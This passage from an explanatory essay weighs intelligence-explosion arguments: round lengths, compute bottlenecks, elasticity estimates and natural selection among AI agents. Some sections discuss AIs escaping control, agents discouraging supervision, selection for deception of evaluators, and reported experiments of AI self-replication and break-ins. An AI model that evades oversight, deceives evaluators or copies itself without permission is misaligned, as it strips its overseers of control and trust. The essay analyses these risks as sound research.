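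This also shows why r alone doesn't determine the speed. In their model, labour counts for less because experiments need computing power too, so the equivalents of λ and β are 0.3 and 0.25. The ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, compared with 7 per cent in the earlier example.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) describe a different route to a singularity. Their newer model includes other kinds of research besides software, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Progress in one field can help another, so a weak software loop may get enough support from the rest of the economy to produce a singularity. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other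 sectors produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation advanced quickly enough. This makes a weak software loop less reassuring, though the date depends on treating improvement as a continuous flow.

### Why the length of a round matters

In an equation like Jones's, each tiny gain feeds straight back into research. But AI development happens in rounds, because people or AI systems have to design, train and deploy a model before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that these rounds make a singularity much harder to reach.

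The series of two years, one year, six months and so on, which Chalmers used to fit infinitely many rounds into four years, goes back at least to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In Solomonoff's version, from 1985, the engineers who keep doubling the speed of computers are themselves programs running on those computers, so each doubling halves the time they need for the next. The series works because the rounds themselves get shorter, and Ord turned this into a general theorem about generation time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Ability then reaches a singularity if, and only if, both of these are true:

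1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite amount of time.
2. Ability eventually exceeds every finite level if the rounds continue for ever.

The proof has two cases. If the total time for all rounds is infinite, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite. If the total is finite, infinitely many rounds happen before some date, and ability passes every level by then as long as the gains per round don't shrink toward zero.

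Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their total still grows past any number of years, so even fantastic gains in every round will not produce a singularity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite, and a singularity follows even if the gains get smaller each time, as long as they still add up to more than any fixed amount.

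Rounds very probably cannot shrink to zero. If Solomonoff's rounds could never take less than three months, about the time it now takes to train a leading model, they would shrink to three months by the fourth round and stay there. Computing speed would then double four times a year. Five years from the start, it would be 512 times its original level, and there would be no singularity at the four-year mark or later.

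Growth can be extremely fast even without a singularity. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 2 on some scale, and each round adds the square of its current ability. In a continuous equation, this rule produces a singularity. In three-month rounds, ability rises from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and then over three million at the end of the year. Ord therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity as the default outcome of a strong loop. In the standard equation, growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity.

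The shortest loops are unlikely to get around this. An AI can rewrite its scaffold in seconds. The scaffold is the program that gives a model its instructions and tools, but it is a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the gains should soon run out unless the model also improves. Improving the model takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord suggests that AI progress could first grow steadily at a human pace, then speed up as AI shortens the rounds, then grow steadily at a much faster pace once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally level off.

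Training time is a problem for the Forethought forecasts too, because if software doubles every eleven days, it doubles about eight times during a three-month training run. Developers can add some improvements to an existing AI model without retraining it, but probably not all of them. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their forecasting model in which a company uses part of each software gain to speed up training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and the results hardly changed. This test is a good answer for the first few years' worth of progress, when training might well get several times faster, but not for a true singularity, because it assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter without limit.

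Ord argues that an explosion would be hard to detect early. Suppose a company's AI improves by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Under the standard equation, this pattern would imply a coming singularity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, growth would be faster than exponential and still never reach a singularity. Whether a process has a singularity depends on its whole future path, so it can't be determined from measurements over a short period. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 is some evidence against it, but the evidence is weak either way because current estimates are so close to 1 and the measurements are so rough. Ord recommends that companies also track how long their rounds take, and suggests that governments might require them to report it.

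Whether there is a singularity may matter less than the mathematics suggests. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, the shape of the curve would not change, but the world would get a decade of progress every year. Ord thinks this alone could be dangerously fast, because AI abilities might advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. Davidson and Houlden give about a one-in-five chance to a speed-up of that size over a year, which is near the upper end of what they expect.

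### What the equation requires of people

The growth model does require labour independence. The step from L to C · A replaces the human researchers with AI, and without it the workforce would not grow as the software improved. Davidson and Houlden also tried a less extreme version, in which AI takes over gradually and speeds up progress on the way. AI at first adds 10 per cent to the usual pace, and its contribution builds up over five years. They reached much the same conclusion, but the runaway growth still depends on research that can continue at full speed without people.

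This kind of explosion does not require resource independence. C is computing power that somebody already owns, and the software loop can accelerate while C stays constant, so the AI does not have to acquire more chips. It does need continued access to the chips it uses, because if the owner switched them off, C and progress would both fall to zero. The economic loop in the 2026 model also depends on people deciding to spend the extra output on research.

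The equation has no term for human direction, but Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses the work to understand what is happening, make sure the AI is safe or assess legal risk. Managers can choose any goal, provided that choosing it takes no time. Suppose instead that managers spent a month examining each new generation before letting it work on the next, that the technical work took no time, and that each generation was twice as efficient as the last. Software would still become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year. Regular human approval would rule out a singularity, because each generation would take at least as long as its review, but it would still allow a very fast takeoff. It is unclear how much managers could learn about each generation in a month.

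An escaped AI could run the same loop, and with the same chips and the same returns, the equation would give the same growth. Escape would speed up growth only if it gave the AI more computing power or removed a delay that people had imposed. A company in a race might remove that delay itself by approving each new generation after only a brief review.

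## The view that the loop will keep needing compute, experiments and people

Most sceptics of the breakout scenario accept that AI already helps to improve AI. They doubt that this can become an explosion, because research needs other inputs besides researchers, and those could stay scarce even if AI labour became almost unlimited. Hanson raised an early form of this objection by pointing out how much an AI project gets from outside. The philosopher David Thorstad has since made a broader case, and several economists have tried to quantify the objection.

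### Thorstad's reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He thinks that because such growth would be extraordinary, its defenders need extraordinary evidence, and showing that it is possible isn't enough. He also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

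The first is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took eighteen times as many researchers to keep up that pace. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

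That seems right, but in a loop the number of researchers grows too, and in Thorstad's own chip example it would have grown fast enough. Transistor counts doubled about twenty-one times in those forty-three years, so each doubling raised the effort needed to keep up the pace by only about 14 per cent. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling would have roughly doubled their number. Chip research would then have been an explosive loop, if factories could keep up. Eth and Davidson (2025) found in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that progress in AI software has probably outpaced the growth in research effort behind it, though later estimates of r leave this in doubt.

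Thorstad's next reason is that chips are hard and expensive to keep improving. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, tightly packed circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But these limits mostly apply to hardware, and a software loop would start with existing chips. Software must have limits too, but Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how far away those limits are was partly guesswork.

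He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. This is partly due to the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player 400 points ahead should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and linear gains in rating mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. Nobody knows whether research ability behaves more like the rating or the odds. The objection is also weaker against a loop that uses better software to run more AI workers, since doubling efficiency doubles the number of workers, however intelligent they are.

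The remaining reason, bottlenecks, is the strongest. If a company can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects some part of AI development to be hard to speed up, whether it is mining, building factories or an algorithm that is already close to the best possible. A tenfold limit would rule out growth over many orders of magnitude, but it would still allow a decade of progress every year, which is the pace that worries Ord.

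Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and he sets aside weaker economic claims about AI and growth, which he says deserve separate consideration. His arguments therefore count heavily against the minds that Good and Chalmers imagined, but much less against a few years of progress happening in one year.

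### When researchers outnumber experiments

The computing power needed for experiments is the obvious candidate for a bottleneck in AI research. If a company with a fixed stock of chips gets a thousand times as many AI researchers, each has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. How much the company gains depends on how well extra thinking can make up for the experiments it can't run.

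Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). A common formula for combining two inputs, here with equal weights, is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power for research, L is research labour, and F is the effective research effort they produce together. All three start at 1. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes F = 2KL/(K + L). With K fixed at 1, F approaches 2 as L grows, so even unlimited AI labour can't more than double research effort. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(K × L), and a thousand times as much labour gives about 32 times the effort.

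| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The same formula gives Thorstad's tenfold limit when the elasticity is 0.5 and the part that can't speed up has a weight of one tenth. Davidson and Houlden expected a 900-fold increase in labour to make software progress about eight times as fast. With the values in the second row of the table, that increase would not quite double research effort.

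The formula assumes that a thousand workers contribute a thousand times as much as one, which overstates the contribution of AI labour. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development but that friction will slow the process, because agents repeat more of each other's work as a company puts more agents and computing power into a problem. The λ in the growth equation represents this duplication.

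Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how the elasticity affects a software loop when the stock of chips is fixed. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a human research team of constant size could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, an explosion is possible but the feedback is weaker. With equal weights, λ in the growth equation would have to be more than twice β, whereas without the bottleneck it only has to be larger than β. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can eventually make up for the missing compute, so λ again only has to be larger than β.

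### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, companies tend to buy more of it per researcher. How much more they buy indicates how easily one can replace the other.

Their first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which falls in the bottom row of the table. Their second gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the top row. So the same records supported both the conclusion that a shortage of compute would do almost no harm and the conclusion that it would make extra researchers useless.

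The calculations differ in what they treat as the scarce input. In the first, it is raw computing power. Its price fell sharply relative to pay, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if computing power could replace staff. In the second, the scarce input is experiments close to the size of a leading model. Leading models grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them.

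Neither calculation is clearly better. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. Both use only twenty-seven observations, each covering one company in one year, and staff records that don't separate researchers from other employees. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But a constant ratio would mean that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and the second calculation tries to measure the effect of changes in that number.

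Better records might not be enough to settle the elasticity. In the table, ten times the labour gives between 2.7 and 3.2 times the effort at any elasticity from 0.8 to 1, a difference that researchers could easily miss in ordinary business data. With unlimited labour, effort levels off at 16 times its starting level if the elasticity is 0.8, but has no ceiling if it is 1. The elasticity may also change as labour becomes abundant, because researchers would use up the easy ways of saving compute first.

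A year later, a larger group that included both Whitfill and Wu still called the findings inconclusive and did not offer a new estimate (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). They suggested that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI labour in place of human labour would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

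### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he still expects it to improve much faster than almost any other technology.

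Naam credits the chart of the loop's strength to a model from the Elasticity Institute, the research group of Cunningham, Althoff and their seven co-authors. Their paper was out by July 2026, and they revised it in September. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model, it could if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

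One of the numbers is the return to research, which has the same role as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because estimates suggest that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Another is the gain in ability from more efficient software. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The last is the increase in research effort that each extra point brings.

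With returns of 1, research effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles, or progress slows. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the last number, so they made a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

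On these figures, doubling the loop's strength would take it past the threshold, so it is much closer than Naam's estimate suggests. But the fourfold gain is very probably too high, because it rests on people's estimates of their own productivity, and because speeding up engineers doesn't speed up the whole research effort by the same factor. If the true gain was twofold, the figure falls to about 4 per cent.

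The paper's second method starts with the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI for research, known as inference. It multiplies this share by a factor of between 0.15 and 0.3, which represents how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Companies don't publish the share. If it were a tenth, each point would raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent, and the loop would be five to ten times too weak, as Naam estimates. If it were half, the loop would reach the threshold if the factor were 0.3.

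The share may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. A calculation based on a small share could therefore be out of date within a year.

The model can also put the loop above the threshold. Replacing the threefold figure for yearly software progress with Epoch AI's tenfold figure, with everything else unchanged, lowers the requirement to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent that the fourfold gain implies. However, part of that progress may have depended on more chips, and research effort may have grown faster than threefold. Still, the model's result ranges from "far too weak" to "slightly too weak" to "strong enough", depending on which published figures and guesses are used. Naam's estimate and the paper's are therefore not two independent pieces of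 evidence against an explosion.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, were cautious about the result. In a 2026 METR note, they called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also wrote that each point of ability seems to be bringing larger research gains than it used to, so an average since early 2025 may understate the loop's current strength.

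Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. That argument predates METR's November assessment, in which, Salvaggio reports, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace and tentatively credited AI with most of the increase. A faster pace is not necessarily self-sustaining. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. That fits a loop that still relies on growing budgets, but it would also fit the early part of an explosion, when more effort goes in every year and AI supplies more and more of it.

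### Ways to get more from the same chips

People who expect a software explosion reply that researchers can save compute. The simplest way is to run smaller experiments. If the results from a small model carry over to a large one, a company can test many more ideas on the same chips. A company can also choose its experiments better. An AI researcher with a month of thinking time for every hour of computing time could check the reasoning, search older results for the answer and drop the tests it was unlikely to learn from.

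Either change has the same effect as more chips. If AI researchers learned to get ten times as much from each unit of compute, then even at an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling on research effort would rise from 2 to 20. That would be enough for a very fast year, but the gain would come only once. Whitfill and Wu point out that learning from smaller experiments doesn't change the conditions for an explosion if it reduces the compute needed by a fixed factor. The reduction would have to keep growing as AI improved, until AI could predict most results without running the experiments.

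Better algorithms are a third possibility. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model, an experiment with that model needs half as much compute. But Whitfill and Wu argue that the company would also use the method to make its leading model more capable. If experiments have to keep up with the leading model to be useful, they need as large a share of the chips as before. The method therefore saves compute on questions that researchers can answer with an older or weaker model, but it may save none on questions about how the newest models behave.

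Much past progress also depended on ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who take this finding from Hans Gundlach and others, illustrate an extreme case with a simple equation, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. A loop like this would stall even with perfect researchers and experiments that used no resources.

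Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the past may be a poor guide here. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited large training runs and little reason to look for methods that would get more from a fixed supply. A company with millions of AI researchers and no new chips would look for the second kind. Neither side can tell from spending records whether it would find them, because that depends on algorithms nobody has discovered yet.

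Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity multiplies by about 3.3 each year. Even if researchers had no way to save compute, research could keep growing roughly as fast as its supply of chips, as long as someone kept paying for them. These models hold the stock of chips fixed to test whether software progress could explode within a few months without more hardware.

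### What only people can supply

A shortage of chips limits the speed of research whether people or an AI direct it. People control the supply because they own the factories and data centres, sign the contracts and grant the permits, and they can refuse. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI that escaped with a tenth of its company's chips could run only a tenth as many experiments, so the shortage would limit its research more than before.

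Research judgement is a different kind of input because it comes from people themselves. If AI could do everything except choose the right questions, human researchers would take the place of compute in the table. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, unlimited AI labour and a fixed human staff would only double research effort. This is the version of the sceptical case in which an explosion would have to wait for labour independence. It holds only while AI lacks that judgement, whereas the compute bottleneck would remain even if AI surpassed every human researcher.

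AI can produce some of its own training data, such as practice problems in mathematics or programming whose answers it can check itself. It can't so easily find out how a nurse handles a difficult shift, or whether a client was happy with a contract a year later. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a common story about fast takeoff, in which AI automates its own research, then makes its own training data and soon discovers how to learn as efficiently as people. Sceptics think this story overlooks problems that would slow takeoff considerably. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

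Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is more likely in the near term to advance rapidly in work that a computer can check than to speed up in every kind of work. AI research includes many such tasks, so the software loop might need little new data from people even while AI still needed a lot of it to do other jobs well.

If compute is the tightest limit, the speed of a breakout depends more on chips than on independence from people. When the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5 and AI labour is already abundant, doubling the number of chips doubles research effort, but doubling the workforce adds almost nothing. An owner who wanted a faster loop could buy more chips and keep the AI under control.

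## The view that natural selection is the danger, with or without an explosion

People who forecast an explosion and people who doubt it disagree mainly about how fast AI can improve. Another group, including evolutionary biologists and AI researchers, thinks the pace matters less than which AI systems get copied. If the systems that spread most widely serve people badly, people could gradually lose control to AI that is improving slowly or not at all.

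### The conditions for selection

Natural selection doesn't need genes, or even living things. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from each other.
2. Heredity: new members resemble the ones they came from.
3. Differential fitness: some variants leave more copies than others.

Software can meet all three conditions. Companies adapt one general model to many purposes, which produces variation. A copied file is identical to the original, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses the architecture, data and methods of earlier ones. Users keep some versions and abandon others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and the technology behind Google's Chrome spread further when Microsoft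 built Internet Explorer's replacement on it.

An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s combines the conditions. In words, and in the form that Harris (2026) uses in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, it is:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

Here z is any trait, w is the number of copies a variant leaves compared with the average, and Δz is how far the copies differ from their parent. The first term is the effect of selection. The second covers any change during copying, including changes people make on purpose.

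Suppose that one AI agent in ten hides its mistakes, and that companies copy these agents 1.2 times as often as the others because their records look cleaner. After one round, selection has raised their share from 10 per cent to about 11.8 per cent. If developers train the habit out of 15 per cent of the new copies that have it, the share drops back to 10 per cent. So meeting Lewontin's conditions means only that selection is at work, and deliberate design can still cancel or outweigh its effect.

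Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what selection does to current AI agents. Each population had twenty agents using the same Claude model and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer. In one market, agents paid a 500-unit fine for a wrong answer, while in the other they paid no fine but were charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents.

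In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the market with token charges, agents wrote about half as much by the end, and their accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Agents that work through a problem in writing get more answers right, so a charge for writing selected against accuracy too. By the last rounds, the agents' prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founding agent. A comparison group, in which the researchers removed agents at random, showed no such fall in accuracy.

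No agent could have planned this result, because none knew the rules of its market, got feedback or remembered earlier rounds. The researchers hadn't asked for bad arithmetic either, although they wrote the rules and carried out every replacement. A customer who checked the answers would have stopped it. The experiment is good evidence that selection can, in only 25 rounds, produce a harmful trait that nobody wanted, at least where nobody checks for it.

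### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects something similar to happen across the economy. He argues that many competing companies and governments will build AI systems and their customers will adapt them further, so there will be a varied population of agents. He considers this more likely than one system suddenly becoming all-powerful, because AI agents are already spreading and improving at particular tasks.

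Companies then delegate more work to an AI that is faster and cheaper than an employee. Managers check its output carefully at first, but after months without a correction, the checks start to look like a waste of money. Eventually a company stops giving detailed instructions and just asks for a new marketing campaign like the successful ones. For such open-ended tasks, the AI may be allowed to spend the company's money, manage other AIs, and hire and fire people. Hendrycks expects companies that refuse to hand over these decisions to lose out to those that do hand them over.

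Being useful helps an agent spread, and so does merely seeming useful. An agent so embedded in a firm's daily operations that removing it would be expensive is more likely to still be running next year than one that is easy to switch off. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", and it will sometimes make more money. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help an agent's own information spread, often to others' detriment. Selfishness in this sense doesn't require intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, unknowingly makes its ant host climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

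Hendrycks then argues that selfishness and delegation reinforce each other. Agents that discourage people from supervising them get less supervision, which makes it easier for even more selfish agents to spread. If AIs also design their successors, people have less influence over each new generation. Cooperation can evolve too, as it has in ants, but he doubts that AI development offers the right conditions for it.

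The step from "spreads well" to "selfish" is the weakest part of the argument. What spreads in a market depends on what buyers reward, and buyers also want software that does as they ask. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals, which people have bred to be docile. Hendrycks accepts that developers have some commercial incentive to make AI safe, but he thinks the demand for performance outweighs it. His evidence is that developers moved from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules anyone could inspect, to neural networks that even their makers don't fully understand. That shows buyers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will knowingly accept agents that work against them.

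Whether people can tell when an AI is deceiving them probably matters most. Harris models a population of AIs that design their own successors while people decide which of them get computing power. In this model, one generation can differ so much from the last that fitness need not rise at all. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, the population concentrates on the fittest designs it can reach. If fooling human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, those designs will be both capable and deceptive, even though people decide which AIs get computing power.

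Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment, which would help against flattery and concealment. But the token charge in the market experiment was objective, and the agents still became worse at their job because the charge measured the wrong thing.

### How fast a variant spreads

Yudkowsky used the arithmetic of selection to show how slowly evolution works. The same arithmetic gives much shorter times for software, because the time depends on the number of generations and a generation of software can be very short.

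If p is a variant's share of the population, its odds are p/(1 − p). Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + s, where s is the variant's advantage in copying. A variant that starts as one in a million reaches half the population when its odds reach 1, which takes n generations:

n = ln(999,999) / ln(1 + s)

With an advantage of 1 per cent, n is about 1,390. With 10 per cent it is about 145.

| Copying advantage | Generations to reach half | Generations of an hour | Generations of a day | Generations of six months |
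|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,390 | 58 days | 3.8 years | 695 years |
| 10% | 145 | 6 days | 5 months | 72 years |
| 100% | 20 | 20 hours | 20 days | 10 years |

Companies replace their leading models closer to every six months. At that pace, small advantages are irrelevant, because people will have redesigned everything many times before selection has any visible effect. There are also only a few leading models, so no variant starts as one in a million. Prompts, fine-tuned versions and agents, by contrast, are numerous and easy to change, and a generation of a day or less is realistic for them. If selection matters soon, it will probably be among them.

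The variant in this calculation has the same abilities at the end as at the start, and its advantage stays at 1 per cent. That small, fixed advantage is sufficient if the copying goes on for long enough, whereas an intelligence explosion needs gains that continually produce further gains.

The spread would also be hard to notice at first. With daily generations and a 1 per cent advantage, the variant would stay below 1 per cent of the population for two and a half years, then grow from 1 per cent to half in about fifteen months.

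The formula leaves out luck. In the standard textbook model, a single new copy with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of establishing itself, because most such lines die out by accident while they are still rare. The formula also assumes that a variant spreads only by producing descendants, but a useful change to software can be copied straight into existing agents. If developers, or the agents themselves, copied one into a tenth of the population, the variant would need only about 220 more generations to reach half, even with a 1 per cent advantage.

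### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a related case in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is known for work on the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single-celled to multicellular organisms.

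They describe two ways such evolution could happen. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, much as farmers do with cattle. Researchers already use this method to improve prompts, learning algorithms, and self-modifying coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria. Systems compete for computing power and other resources, and the ones that persist and multiply become common.

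Müller and colleagues think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, but not safe. Farmers have bred cows for milk and wheat for grain, and neither trait helps the organism escape the farmer. AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape them. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour. A test of behaviour can easily miss a failure that is catastrophic but very rare.

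Evolution among AIs could also be faster because AIs can inherit what earlier ones learned, which animals mostly can't. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms that come from years of hammering. But if an AI agent learns a better way of working, someone can write the improvement into its prompt or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and every later copy will have it. AI systems can also borrow from unrelated lines, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from other kinds of bacteria. An AI could even work out what it lacked and search the internet for suitable code instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

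Most of the direct evidence about ecosystems comes from much simpler programs. Around 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves. Ray had first considered running them directly in a real computer's memory, but colleagues worried that they might spread, so he wrote them in a code that runs only on the simulated computer.

Ray started with one program of 80 instructions. In an endless loop, it located its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory, copied itself into the block, and set the copy running (Ray 1995). Random errors altered some of the instructions. A "time slicer" shared out processor time, and a "reaper" killed off the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that "nothing else was predefined" apart from what he called the physics and chemistry of the programs'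 world.

Parasites soon appeared, which were programs that had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. They were shorter, so they took less time to reproduce. Immune hosts then evolved, followed by "hyper-parasites" that exploited the parasites. Programs that could reproduce only in cooperating groups evolved later, followed by cheats that took advantage of the groups. Ray reported that all of this emerged spontaneously from the one ancestor.

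The parasites are relevant to whether danger needs an explosion because they could do so little. They were damaged copies of their ancestor that couldn't reproduce alone, and they spread because they did less. The same is true of the agents in the market experiment that stopped showing their working. In both cases, exploitation or bad service increased while ability fell.

Tierra is weaker evidence about what will happen outside a laboratory. Ray gave the programs the ability to copy themselves and built in the mutations and deaths, and the programs had nothing to do except reproduce. Most AI systems exist because someone wants them for a task and pays to run them. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, *Evolvable AI* acknowledges that people still maintain the systems, that open-ended self-improvement has stayed in closed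 test environments, and that no known agent can fully replicate itself.

By July, the same three scientists were stressing how close the last of these had come. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems broke into computers to copy themselves. They granted that evolution hadn't produced these abilities, but an agent that can copy itself without permission could start an ecosystem scenario. Such an agent needs somewhere to run for long enough to leave descendants.

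### Harm without high intelligence

On this account, AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus. The virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. A replicator also doesn't have to be hostile to do harm. The bacteria that first released oxygen into the atmosphere made much of the planet unlivable for earlier forms of life as a by-product of how they grew.

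*Robot Evolution*, an earlier discussion of machines that evolve bodies as well as software, similarly argued that robots with no more than animal intelligence could do serious harm, particularly if large numbers of them cooperated, as ants and wasps do.

These examples show that simple things can hurt cleverer ones, but they are weaker evidence that the threat is large. Rabies kills tens of thousands of people a year but has never come close to displacing humanity, and people have kept computer worms at a tolerable level for decades. The institute says that an efficient replicator would "sooner or later" take resources that people need to survive. It would first have to survive every attempt to remove it, which probably takes considerable ability. The danger therefore still depends on how capable the systems are, even if human-level intelligence is not the right threshold.

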